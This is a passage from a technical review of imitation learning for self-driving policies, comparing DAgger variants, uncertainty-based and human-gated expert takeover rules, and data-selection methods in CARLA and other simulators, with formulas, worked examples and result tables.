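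The result seems to conflict with *Lao Siji*, where removing human recordings seen from shifted or rotated positions lowered the score by 0.063. But those altered recordings cover 70,000 moments from ordinary driving, while the pushes are concentrated at junctions in a limited set of scenes. *Lao Siji* suggests that broad coverage makes the altered recordings useful, but does not test this. Recovery data may therefore be useful as general preparation, but these experiments give no reason to expect that adding more at a known weak spot will fix the failures there.

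### When extra rounds stop helping

In *Lao Siji*, the first two of five rounds of data collection produced about 0.115 of the 0.142 gain. The last three together added 0.027, and the fifth made no measurable difference.

The first and fourth rounds supplied only penalties, with no target paths, and the second was the first to include the teacher's corrections. So the policy had made most of its gain by the time it had seen one round of corrections, and the fifth round, which supplied more corrections of the same kind, produced no measurable further gain. A separate test on an earlier version also found no clear benefit from a second round of corrections.

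Rounds two to five all used the same 719 scenes. The later rounds may have added so little because a policy that already follows the route in most of these scenes makes few new path errors for the teacher to correct. New places might have made those rounds more useful, but the experiment did not test this. It therefore shows only that improvement levelled off early for one policy on one set of scenes. In Super Tux Kart, where each round added only one lap, the policy was still improving slightly after the fifth.

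A developer can reasonably expect a few rounds of data collection to remove many of the off-road events and missed turns that remain after cloning. If the remaining failures are mostly collisions at junctions, another round with the same teacher is unlikely to help. The developer would need labels that show when to brake or wait, and a test in which other drivers respond to the policy's car.

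## Can the policy's own uncertainty decide when the expert takes over?

DAgger lets the policy drive into bad situations, which is risky in a real car and doesn't always produce useful training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Data Aggregation for Imitation Learning in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang and Wang, 2024) shows a policy driving along a pavement in CARLA and reports that the expert often couldn't recover from such places. Several methods therefore use the policy's uncertainty to decide when the expert takes over.

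Handing control to the expert when the policy's uncertainty is high can make data collection safer. The evidence that this also produces a better policy comes from a few small simulator studies, and a trigger that relies on uncertainty alone doesn't react when the policy is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

### Too little data or noisy data

A policy can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or variation in the data. For example, if the policy receives no route command and reaches a fork where half the recorded drivers went left and half went right, another thousand recordings won't settle which way to go. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data. If snow covers the road and only two of the training recordings contain snow, more recordings in snow would help. Only epistemic uncertainty is a good reason to ask the expert for more examples.

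The two kinds add up to the total. In the notation of Wang and Wang, slightly rearranged,

$$H(a\mid x,D) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(a\mid x,\omega)\big] \;+\; I(a;\omega\mid x,D)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x$ the observation, $D$ the training data and $\omega$ one set of network parameters that fits those data. The entropy $H$ is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more actions. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second, the mutual information, is the epistemic part.

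Many versions of a policy can fit the recordings equally well. If every version gives "left" and "right" a 50% chance each, their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it aleatoric because the versions agree. If half the versions give "left" a 100% chance and the other half give "right" a 100% chance, the average prediction and its entropy are the same, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A trigger that uses only the total entropy responds the same way in both cases.

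### Dropout sampling and ensembles

Researchers can't train every version of a network that fits the data, so they use a few approximations. One is Monte Carlo dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training, and Monte Carlo dropout continues to do so during the drive. The software passes the same camera image through the network several times, for example 20, with different units switched off each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate.

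An ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. Their outputs are similar where there are plenty of training examples and tend to differ elsewhere. The computation needed to train and run an ensemble grows in proportion to its size, whereas dropout needs only one trained network but many passes through it.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) compares ensembles with dropout by fitting a wavy curve to only eight points. The reference is a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Ensembles of ten networks resembled it more closely than dropout did, and the simplest ensemble needed 300 passes through the training data instead of 2,400. The comparison was made by eye on noiseless data, so it is weak evidence for how the methods would perform on camera images.

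*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested how well both estimators predict failures in a driving simulator. Ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks.

### Three takeover rules

The earliest of these rules doesn't estimate uncertainty directly. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second, smaller network to predict when the policy's steering would differ too much from the expert's. They call this network the safety policy and the whole method SafeDAgger. A situation counts as unsafe if

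$$(\hat s - s)^2 > \tau,\qquad \tau = 0.0025$$

where $\hat s$ is the policy's steering and $s$ the expert's, both between −1 and 1. The threshold therefore allows a difference of 0.05. It made about 22% of the initial training examples unsafe. During collection, the expert drives whenever the safety policy predicts an unsafe situation, and only those situations go into the training set. Because the safety policy predicts the error from the camera policy's internal features, the software doesn't have to ask the expert first.

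Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, instead compare dropout samples with the expert's action $a^*$. They draw $N$ actions $a_j$ from the policy and let it drive only if

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{\lVert a_j-a^*\rVert\le\tau\}\ \ge\ p$$

The left side is the share of samples within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action. With $p = 0.6$, one of the settings they used, the policy would keep control if seven of ten samples were within $\tau$ and lose it if only five were.

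EnsembleDAgger, the same researchers' later method, splits this into two conditions. With $\bar a$ as the average action of the ensemble and $\sigma^2$ as the variance of its members' actions, the policy drives only if

$$\lVert\bar a-a^*\rVert^2\le\tau\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma^2\le\chi$$

The first condition limits how far the policy's actions can differ from the expert's, and the second limits the policy's uncertainty. Menda and colleagues added the second condition because a fixed limit on the difference is too strict when the car is far from danger and too loose when it is close. They reason that experts keep their distance from danger, so an unfamiliar situation is probably riskier.

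That assumption is doubtful for driving. Expert drivers routinely pass close to parked cars, cyclists and oncoming traffic, so a policy that imitates them can be very familiar with situations where a small error causes a crash. The researchers acknowledge that such bottlenecks are a weakness of the method.

EnsembleDAgger was tested on a simulated pendulum and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running figure, but not on driving. On the pendulum, using only disagreement with the expert to trigger a takeover let the policy act in scattered, often dangerous states where its output happened to match the expert's. On HalfCheetah, the policy's uncertainty alone was the better trigger because it produced a better policy for the same loss of performance during data collection.

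### When the policy is confidently wrong

Suppose the expert steers at −0.20 on a bend, but five networks in an ensemble output 0.00, 0.01, −0.01, 0.00 and 0.00. Their variance is 0.00004, so a trigger based on uncertainty leaves the policy in control. The squared difference from the expert's steering is 0.04, which is 16 times SafeDAgger's threshold.

The networks in an ensemble can easily agree on a wrong action when they all learn the same shortcut from the same recordings. Retrained copies of WA-JEPA, for instance, would probably all ignore the turn command and miss the same turns. Even a fork in the road can produce false agreement. If every network outputs one steering value and trains on squared error, they will all steer between the left and right branches.

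| Method | What the trigger measures | Does it need the expert's action to decide? | If the policy is confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Predicted steering error | No, only to train the predictor | Takes over if the predictor has learned to recognise the error |
| DropoutDAgger | Share of samples near the expert's action | Yes, at every step | Takes over |
| EnsembleDAgger | Doubt and distance from the expert's action | Yes, unless doubt is already too high | Takes over |
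| Doubt alone | Spread of the policy's outputs | No | Leaves the policy in control |

DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger catch the error only because they compare the policy with the expert. This comparison is easy with a programmed expert, but a human expert would again have to steer a car that doesn't respond.

SafeDAgger avoids this, but its predictor can fail in other ways. It receives the camera policy's internal features, so it may miss a pedestrian that those features don't represent. Its definition of error also ignores braking. If the policy steers straight towards a stationary car, and the expert would also steer straight but brake hard, the recorded error is zero.

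### How UAIL scores uncertainty

Cui and colleagues designed UAIL (Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning) for human experts, and its trigger uses only the policy's outputs. It runs each camera image through the network several times with dropout and sorts the outputs into small ranges, or bins. The score at step $k$ is

$$U_k=\big[\,\text{TD}_k\cdot H_k\cdot \text{VR}_k+\lambda\,\text{SD}_k\,\big]^2$$

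The variation ratio VR is the share of samples outside the most common bin. $H$ is the entropy of the samples over the bins. SD, which the paper calls a standard deviation, is in fact the average distance from the most common value. TD, the temporal divergence, measures how much the distribution has changed since the previous step. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\text{TD}_k=\sum_c p_k(c)\,\ln\frac{p_k(c)}{p_{k-1}(c)}$$

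where $p_k(c)$ is the share of samples in bin $c$ at step $k$. The weight $\lambda$ brings the two terms inside the brackets to a similar size.

Suppose 14 of 20 steering samples are at zero, four are at 0.1 to the left and two are at 0.1 to the right. Suppose also that in the previous step, 18 were at zero and one was on each side.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| VR | 1 − 14/20 | 0.30 |
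| $H$ | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 |
| SD | (6 × 0.1) / 20 | 0.03 |
| TD | 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) | 0.17 |

The product of TD, $H$ and VR is 0.041. With $\lambda = 1$, the score is (0.041 + 0.03)², or about 0.005.

Because the formula multiplies the first three quantities, the score can fall even when the policy is as undecided as before. If the previous step had the same 14, four and two samples, TD would be zero, making the product zero, and the score would fall to 0.0009. The formula therefore responds most strongly when the policy's uncertainty is changing. Cui and colleagues multiplied the quantities because each was noisy on its own, and they say the best form of the score may differ between tasks and networks.

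The policy controls both steering and throttle, so the researchers calculate a score for each and add them, weighting the throttle score by 0.6.

### The time window and the takeover

A single high score can be a fluke, so UAIL adds up the scores from the last $T$ steps, and the expert takes over if the sum exceeds a threshold $\eta$. With a hypothetical window of five steps and a threshold of 0.02, four steps with scores slightly above 0.005 would trigger a takeover. A longer window filters out more of the brief fluctuations but can delay the takeover.

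The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the policy on the demonstrations collected so far.
2. Start a drive, and at each step draw the dropout samples and compute the score.
3. Store the current situation with the expert's action, whoever is driving.
4. If the scores in the window add up to more than $\eta$, let the expert's action move the car. Otherwise let the policy's action move it.
5. When the new batch is full, return to step 1.

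The policy regains control as soon as the sum falls to the threshold or below. Step 3 also requires the expert to provide an action while the policy is driving, so a human driver using UAIL must still steer along with the policy.

The sampling takes time. With 20 samples per image, the researchers' computer completed about three steps a second while also running CARLA. At 30 km/h, a car travels almost 3 metres between steps.

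### How well uncertainty predicts infractions

Before collecting any data, Cui and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty score rose before an infraction. They tested the policy released by Codevilla and colleagues in CARLA's Town 2, where it hadn't trained. A warning counted as correct if an infraction followed within 3, 5 or 10 steps (about one to three seconds). They plotted the share of infractions caught against the share of false alarms at every threshold (an ROC curve). The combined score did better than the spread of the steering or throttle samples alone.

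The paper plots these curves but does not report the areas under them, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. The best threshold also depended on the route command. The test focused on cases where the policy was known to commit infractions, and alarms are less useful when infractions are rare because a larger share of them are false. Suppose a trigger catches 80% of the moments that precede an infraction and gives a false alarm in 5% of all others. If one moment in ten precedes an infraction, 64% of the alarms are correct, but this falls to 7% if only one moment in 200 does.

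The score was also a weak sign of unfamiliar surroundings. Its median averaged 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in the new one, a difference of 4%. The type of manoeuvre mattered more. The median was 0.868 on right turns in the familiar town, in familiar weather and without traffic, but 0.740 when the policy followed the road in the new town in new weather. With one threshold for every command, the expert would take over more often on those right turns than when the policy followed the road in the new town.

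Wang and Wang repeated the infraction test with another estimator, which gave larger areas under the curves than dropout for every command. Prediction was still poor when the command was to go straight, which they attributed to the low uncertainty of straight driving. If the policy has low uncertainty as it drives into the back of a queue of traffic, a trigger based on uncertainty is unlikely to hand control to the expert.

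### Twelve drivers and three ways to collect data

UAIL's main experiment compared three ways of collecting new data. The twelve human drivers spent a total of two hours on each condition. In the first, the policy had control 40% of the time, at random moments. In the second, software disturbed the human's driving every five frames with noise of up to 30 degrees from the current heading. In the third, UAIL switched control between the human and the policy.

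The researchers added each new set to the same starter set and trained a policy on the result. They also made two comparison sets of equal size from existing recordings, one chosen at random and one made up of the recordings with the highest uncertainty. They then tested every policy at intersections in the training town and in the unseen town.

| Added data | Infraction rate during collection | Success, training town | Success, unseen town | Km per infraction, training town | Km per infraction, unseen town |
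|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starter set) | – | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Existing recordings, random | – | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Existing recordings, most uncertain | – | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| New data, random mixing | 20.1% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| New data, noise | 19.5% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| New data, UAIL | 13.8% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

During data collection, the infraction rate was about 30% lower under UAIL than under either of the other conditions. Part of this difference may be due to how often the human drove, but this cannot be checked because the paper reports the policy's share of control only for random mixing.

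The UAIL policy also succeeded most often. In the unseen town, it completed 61% of the routes, compared with 51% after collection with noise and 44% after random mixing. In the training town, it did about as well as the policy from the noise condition. The lead of ten percentage points in one town is encouraging but not conclusive without a measure of variation between training runs.

The policy trained on the most uncertain existing recordings drove slightly farther per infraction than UAIL, with 0.67 kilometres compared with 0.63 in the unseen town and 0.90 compared with 0.88 in the training town. Its data also required no new driving. However, a policy that never learned to turn can score misleadingly well on this measure. For example, the policy trained on the starter set drove 0.56 kilometres per infraction in the unseen town, but its success rate was only 24%.

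This experiment compared UAIL with one-step versions of DAgger and DART, which left out DAgger's further rounds and DART's adjustment of the noise. It supports the claim that, in one round of data collection, switching at uncertain moments works better than switching at random. It can't establish that UAIL beats the full version of either method.

### A comparison over several rounds

Wang and Wang come closer to testing against full DAgger. Their baseline is DARB, a DAgger variant that runs for several rounds, favours critical situations such as turns and intersections, and keeps the training set at a fixed size. They changed how it collects data so that the expert takes over when the policy is uncertain.

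The policy uses mean-field variational inference instead of dropout. Each network parameter has a bell curve of plausible values rather than one fixed value, and training adjusts the centre and width of each curve. To estimate uncertainty, the policy repeatedly draws a set of values from these curves and compares the resulting actions. The average estimate settled after about ten draws, while the dropout estimate was still fluctuating.

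The takeover threshold changes from round to round. It equals the mean uncertainty plus one standard deviation, so about 16% of situations would exceed it if the uncertainty values were normally distributed. The expert had to drive less often as the policy improved.

On busy CARLA routes, the policy scored 27.9 out of 100, 32% higher than DARB's implied score of about 21. With UAIL's dropout estimate in the same training framework, the policy did better than with the original UAIL but worse than with variational inference, so the framework and the estimator both seem to matter. This is the best evidence that an uncertainty trigger can improve the final driving policy, although it comes from the method's own developers and 27.9 is still a low score.

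The uncertainty-triggered policy handled traffic lights worse than DARB. The researchers found that its uncertainty estimates were unreliable there, and they suspect that the network has trouble perceiving small objects. Their uncertainty network works on features from the driving network, so it can't flag a light that those features miss. The overall result exceeded DARB's when they also sampled critical situations by fixed rules, which can call for the expert even when the policy's estimated uncertainty is low. These situations included intersections, pedestrians and a time to collision below 2.4 seconds.

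Wang and Wang say that they focus mainly on data (aleatoric) uncertainty, but the entropy they calculate is the total in the formula above, which includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Their trigger may therefore use some of the expert's time on situations where expert behaviour simply varies. They did not compare it with a trigger based on mutual information, which would isolate the epistemic part.

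### Using confidence during the drive

An uncertainty estimate can also change how the policy drives after training, with no expert present. Delavari, Khalil and Kwon (2025), in *CARIL*, built a CARLA steering policy with two outputs. One is an exact steering value, and the other gives a probability to each of 11 steering ranges. Software compares the two at every step:

- If one range has a probability of at least 0.9 and the exact value lies in or next to it, the software keeps the exact value.
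- If one range has a probability of at least 0.9 but the exact value lies further away, the software replaces it with an average of random values from that range, which is usually close to the middle.
- If no range reaches 0.5 and the entropy is above 1.5, the software keeps the exact value.
- In all other cases, it averages random values drawn around the exact value.

The last rule changes little because such an average usually stays close to its starting value. The method therefore makes large corrections only when the second output has very high confidence. When both outputs have low confidence, the policy drives as before. If the second output is wrong but has high confidence, it can make good steering worse.

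Delavari and colleagues drove three routes ten times each, with and without the correction. On a route with two turns, the correction reduced the average maximum deviation from the reference path from 26.0 to 8.9. But the standard deviation without correction was 36.2, so a few drives that went far off the path probably account for much of the difference. The average fell only from 7.1 to 6.7 on a route with one turn, and from 1.56 to 1.50 on a straight road.

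The researchers disabled the brakes and tested only in clear midday weather, in a town that had supplied part of the training data. They measured deviation from the path but not collisions or off-road events. The results suggest that the correction can steady the steering on winding routes, but they don't show whether it reduces crashes.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 directly test whether collecting expert data when an imitation-learned driving policy is uncertain improves that policy. The closest is *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), which compares its own learned trigger for expert help with Thrifty-DAgger, an uncertainty-based method. The test road has two bends, some traffic cones and one roadblock, but no other traffic. After 2,000 training steps, the learned trigger activated only near the cones and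 the roadblock, and after 4,000 it no longer activated. Thrifty-DAgger's trigger kept activating although the policy had improved.

In Wang and Wang's study, by contrast, the expert drove less as training went on. The two studies use different estimators and thresholds. The result from one toy road shows that the threshold has to change as the policy changes, but not that all uncertainty triggers have this flaw.

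Another trigger measures whether the situation is new rather than whether the policy's outputs disagree. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) does this with two networks. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to predict the first's output on the training data. A large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar situation. On a simulated race track, this trigger switched control much less often than an ensemble did, and mostly on the difficult parts of the track. However, like the policy's uncertainty, it does not detect mistakes in familiar situations.

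Much of the newer driving work on such triggers uses reinforcement learning instead of pure imitation. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the expert takes over for a set period when either kind of uncertainty is high, and a pause follows before the next takeover so that control doesn't switch rapidly back and forth. The best version had a 5–7% higher success rate in CARLA than the same kind of learner without advice. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a predicted level of "fear" as its trigger. Both papers provide evidence that expert help at selected moments can be useful, but they don't show how the same trigger would work for a policy that learns only by imitation.

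Recent imitation methods have paid more attention to what the policy should learn from a takeover. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), for example, ran a diagnostic test in CARLA in which a collision triggered the takeover, then examined what the programmed expert would have planned just before it. According to the paper's motion model, 43.2% of the expert's plans in the last 20 frames before the takeover would have led to a collision, compared with 29.6% over the last 40 frames and 0.47% after the takeover.

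The paper gives late intervention and the expert's limited range of manoeuvres as likely reasons. An uncertainty trigger could help by calling the expert while there is still room to brake, if the policy's uncertainty rises early enough. The UAIL experiment measured warnings only up to about three seconds ahead, and it didn't test whether the expert could still have avoided the infraction.

### Safer collection and a safer policy

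Letting the expert do all the driving is the safest way to collect data, but it is the same as behaviour cloning. A takeover rule has to let the policy make some mistakes while preventing the serious ones. Safety during collection and the quality of the trained policy therefore need separate tests.

In the HalfCheetah experiment in *DropoutDAgger*, the dropout rule made training safer, but the final policy was only about as good as those trained with other DAgger variants. During training, the policy and expert together performed as well as the expert alone, while the other variants performed worse. The rule improved both training safety and the final policy in a second experiment, in which a simple simulated car had to find its way out of a room using noisy distance measurements. However, this car moved at a constant speed and had no traffic around it.

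Zhang and Cho give the clearest driving example of this distinction. They tested each policy twice on three unseen tracks in TORCS, a racing simulator, once alone and once with the safety policy free to call the expert. With this help, even the first behaviour-cloned policy drove perfectly, and the expert drove only 7% of the time without traffic and 11% with it. Alone, the policy did not drive well, so the assisted result by itself would wrongly suggest that behaviour cloning had solved the task.

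After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly on its own, and it had improved faster than with DAgger. The researchers gave DAgger the same number of training examples, chosen at random, so SafeDAgger's advantage did not come from having more data. The test covered only three tracks and a few laps, but the policy's own driving did improve.

The threshold largely determines whether a method favours safety during data collection or the safety of the final policy. In the car experiment in *DropoutDAgger*, stricter settings kept collection safe but reduced learning to the level of behaviour cloning, because the policy rarely drove. A developer who collects data only in simulation can use a looser threshold than one with a person in a real car, as long as the expert can still recover from the situations the policy reaches.

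## What changes when a human intervenes, or when data are filtered afterwards?

A trigger based on uncertainty can leave the policy in control while it makes a confident mistake, but a person watching the drive may notice and take over. Researchers can also let the policy drive freely and choose afterwards which situations to train on. Both approaches did better than plain DAgger in the studies that introduced them. Training on situations in which the policy had braked wrongly also seems to have reduced collisions, while training on path corrections alone did not.

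### Takeovers chosen by the driver

In the original DAgger, control can pass between the expert and the policy at any step, so a person turning the wheel may feel the car respond at one moment and not the next, as if the steering lagged. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this changes how people drive, which makes their labels worse. Pilots can similarly make an aircraft oscillate by overcorrecting.

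HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) therefore gives the person uninterrupted control. The policy drives until the person judges that the car is getting into danger. The person then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. In round $i$, the car follows

$$\pi_i(x_t)=g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t)+\big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\hat\pi_i(o_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the full situation, $o_t$ is the part of it that the policy receives, $\pi_H$ is the human driver and $\hat\pi_i$ is the policy. The gate $g$ is 1 while the human has control and 0 otherwise. Only the steps with $g=1$ go into the training set.

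Suppose the policy drifts towards a parked car for three seconds, then the driver takes over and steers around it in two seconds. At ten steps a second, HG-DAgger adds the 20 steps of the rescue to the training data but none of the 30 before it. Plain DAgger would have labelled those 30 too, including the ones where a slight correction would have been enough. HG-DAgger also depends on the driver noticing danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people can't react quickly enough.

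The takeovers also provide a risk threshold. The policy is an ensemble of networks, and its "doubt" is

$$d(o_t)=\lVert \operatorname{diag}(C_t)\rVert_2$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, so its diagonal contains the variances of steering and speed. The software records the doubt at every takeover and sets the threshold $\tau$ to the average of the last quarter of these records. With 40 takeovers, it would average the last ten, which involve a policy close to the final one. EnsembleDAgger needs a limit of this kind but offers no method for choosing it. In HG-DAgger, $\tau$ plays no part in the takeovers and only marks the situations that are probably risky for the finished policy.

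### HG-DAgger in simulation

The test road had two lanes in one direction, with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. The ego vehicle had to weave between these cars without leaving the road. The policy received exact distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles instead of camera images. Kelly and colleagues first cloned a policy from 10,000 labelled steps. Starting from this policy, they gave behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger five further rounds of 2,000 labels each.

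Across eight obstacle layouts, collisions and road departures per metre fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods, though the paper shows these rates only as graphs. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. With the researchers' settings, the human's share of the steps fell from 85% in the first round to about 44% in the fifth, and they suspect that the human's labels got worse as the policy took more of the control. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so with a programmed expert, which isn't affected by a feeling of lag.

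To test the threshold, they started the finished policy from situations on either side of it:

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below $\tau$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above $\tau$ | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

Collisions were 12 times as frequent from the high-doubt starts, and departures 20 times as frequent. The threshold clearly separates safer starts from riskier ones, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference because some high-doubt starts may already have been off the road. Starting positions extended up to 6 metres from the median of a road with two 3-metre lanes.

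### The trial on a real car

Kelly and colleagues then repeated the training on a real car that drove among simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car, and a second person, who could see the obstacles, used an extra steering wheel and pedals.

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Judging by the published rates, each policy drove about one kilometre. A policy that collides once per kilometre on average still has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of driving one kilometre without a collision, so the result can't show that HG-DAgger is safer than DAgger. The six departures after behaviour cloning are harder to attribute to chance, although several may have happened in just one of the five layouts. The researchers warn that the small amount of data limits the statistical significance, and they treat the trial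 only as a sign that the method deserves further testing on real cars.

### Why plain DAgger stopped improving in CARLA

A programmed expert can label every situation the policy reaches, so the difficulty is choosing which ones to train on. Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, studied this with a camera-based policy in CARLA. They used the dense-traffic setting of NoCrash, a benchmark that counts the routes a policy finishes in time without a collision. They trained the policy in one town under four kinds of weather, then added ten new kinds of weather and a second town for the tests.

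The table shows the success rate (%) after each of three rounds. The methods in the second and third rows are the researchers' modified versions of DAgger.

| Method | Training conditions | New weather |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DAgger | 46, 46, 36 | 41, 39, 38 |
| Selected situations only | 47, 50, 57 | 25, 47, 27 |
| Selected situations and replay buffer | 47, 60, 58 | 26, 47, 54 |

Policies trained with plain DAgger performed worse as more data were added, even in the training conditions. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the kind of data DAgger adds. Most town driving is lane following, so each round adds many more examples of that and relatively few close encounters with pedestrians or vehicles. The policy then fits the common case better and reacts worse in the rare ones. All the new data also come from the training town and its four kinds of weather, so the policy can overfit to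 them.

### Choosing critical situations

In each round, the policy drives for about 15 hours, and the software keeps a situation $s$ if

$$H(s) > \alpha\,\max_{s'}H(s')$$

where $H$ measures how useful the situation is and $\alpha$ is a number below 1. In the main version, $H$ is the difference between the policy's braking and the expert's. Suppose the largest difference in a round is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The software then keeps a moment when the expert brakes at 0.9 for a pedestrian and the policy brakes at 0.1, but drops an ordinary stretch of road where neither brakes.

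The researchers set $\alpha$ so that the first round yields about two hours of data. They then keep $\alpha$ fixed, so later rounds yield less data as the policy improves. Collection stops when a round yields less than half an hour.

The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of choosing by braking error and choosing in other ways. The last column averages the four conditions.

| Selection rule | Training | New weather | New town | New town and weather | Average |
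|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 36 | 40 | 18 | 24 | 29.5 |
| Braking error | 50 | 57 | 33 | 26 | 41.5 |
| Error in all controls | 50 | 48 | 30 | 28 | 39.0 |
| Dropout uncertainty | 39 | 36 | 23 | 27 | 31.3 |
| Expert's own driving, highest error | 51 | 54 | 23 | 26 | 38.5 |
| Intersections and turns | 55 | 51 | 33 | 23 | 40.5 |

Filtering the data by braking error gives the best average, but keeping only intersections and turns works almost as well. Filtering by uncertainty hardly improves on the starting policy. Although this experiment used uncertainty to filter data rather than to trigger takeovers, it is further evidence that a policy can be uncertain without driving dangerously.

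Filtering reduces the amount of training data but not the expert's work. Finding two hours of braking errors requires the expert's action for all 15 hours of driving. A program can supply those actions easily, but a person would have to label seven or eight times as much driving as the policy learns from.

The replay buffer keeps the training set at ten hours. To make room for newly selected situations, the software deletes randomly chosen examples of the expert's original driving. After the first round, about two of the ten hours come from the policy's own driving, and that share grows in later rounds. Prakash and colleagues describe this as a gradual shift towards situations in which the policy is uncertain. In the version they recommend, however, the software selects situations by braking error, so the shift is towards situations in which the policy braked wrongly.

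### The NoCrash results

The best results came from a starting policy trained on ten hours of expert driving with small disturbances. The policy learned to correct sideways drift from the disturbances, and learned mostly when to brake from the selected situations. The next table compares this method with CILRS, the previous best policy on the benchmark, which was cloned from the same kind of disturbed data. The ensemble combines the policies from all the rounds.

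| Conditions | Cloned policy | New method | New method, ensemble | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 45 | 62 | 66 | 71 |
| New weather | 39 | 60 | 56 | 72 |
| New town | 23 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| New town and weather | 26 | 25 | 35 | 43 |
| Average | 33 | 45 | 48 | 57 |

According to the paper's abstract, the method has a 16% higher success rate than the previous best and reaches 87% of the expert's performance. The 16% probably means percentage points, because the averages give a relative improvement of almost 50%. But the single policy gains only 12 points and reaches 80% of the expert's success rate, and the ensemble gains 15 points and reaches 85%. Taking the better of the two in each condition gives exactly the figures in the abstract.

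The abstract also reports that collisions fell by an order of magnitude. The supporting breakdown of failures covers the new town in new weather, where the single policy collided much less often than the cloned one but did not finish more routes (25% against 26%). Most of its failures were timeouts. Prakash and colleagues attribute the timeouts to waiting at red lights, which the cloned policy often ran, and to other vehicles sometimes blocking the road. This is plausible, but a policy that stalled without good reason would also time out often and collide rarely. Collisions per kilometre would help distinguish between these explanations.

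Even so, collisions fell in the CARLA study, whereas *Lao Siji*'s path corrections did not reduce them. The expert's labels in the CARLA study included braking, and the selection favoured moments when the policy had used the brake wrongly.

Across five training runs with different random seeds, the average success rate in the new town in new weather was 14.6% for cloning, 17.8% for DAgger after three rounds and 27.0% for the new method, with standard deviations of 3.4, 3.6 and 0.9 points. The cloned policy in the main comparison had scored 26% in the same conditions, so it was probably unusually good. The five-seed averages are better evidence because they depend less on any single training run.

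### Learning from the action the human rejected

A takeover shows what the person wanted to do and also what the person wanted to prevent. HG-DAgger uses only the first. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use both. Their software shows the driver where the car will be over the next second if the policy continues with its current action. If the driver takes over, the software records that the human's action $a^+$ was better than the policy's action $a^-$, both now and in the next four predicted positions. Training then adds this term to the usual cloning loss:

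$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a^+\mid s)-\beta\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the policy makes the human's action more likely relative to the one it replaced. The policy thus learns about dangerous positions that the car never reached. The method assumes that the human's action would still be right a few steps later, which becomes less true as the number of steps grows. Success was highest with a horizon of four steps and fell with longer ones.

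Five students trained policies in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The new method's policy completed 76% of the test routes after 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them driven by people. The next best method, proxy value propagation (PVP), reached 46% with 4,900 human steps. The display may have helped the students intervene earlier, but it can't explain the whole gain, because the new method also did better with a learned expert that used the same takeover rule for every method. In that test, it reached 80% after 6,000 steps, while PVP reached 56% after 10,000. The comparison did not include HG-DAgger.

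### Collisions during training

Cai and colleagues plot the safety cost during training but give no figures, while two other MetaDrive studies do. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts collisions with vehicles and obstacles. Its method, H-DSAC, gives the human's action a value of 1 and the rejected action a value of −1, then uses reinforcement learning to spread these values to other situations. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) counts safety violations. Its method, RAIL, also uses reinforcement learning and adds a safety layer that adjusts the policy's action when the estimated risk is high. Intervention-weighted regression (IWR) is an imitation method that gives takeovers extra weight.

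| Method | Training steps | Events in training | Events per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Li and colleagues* | | | | |
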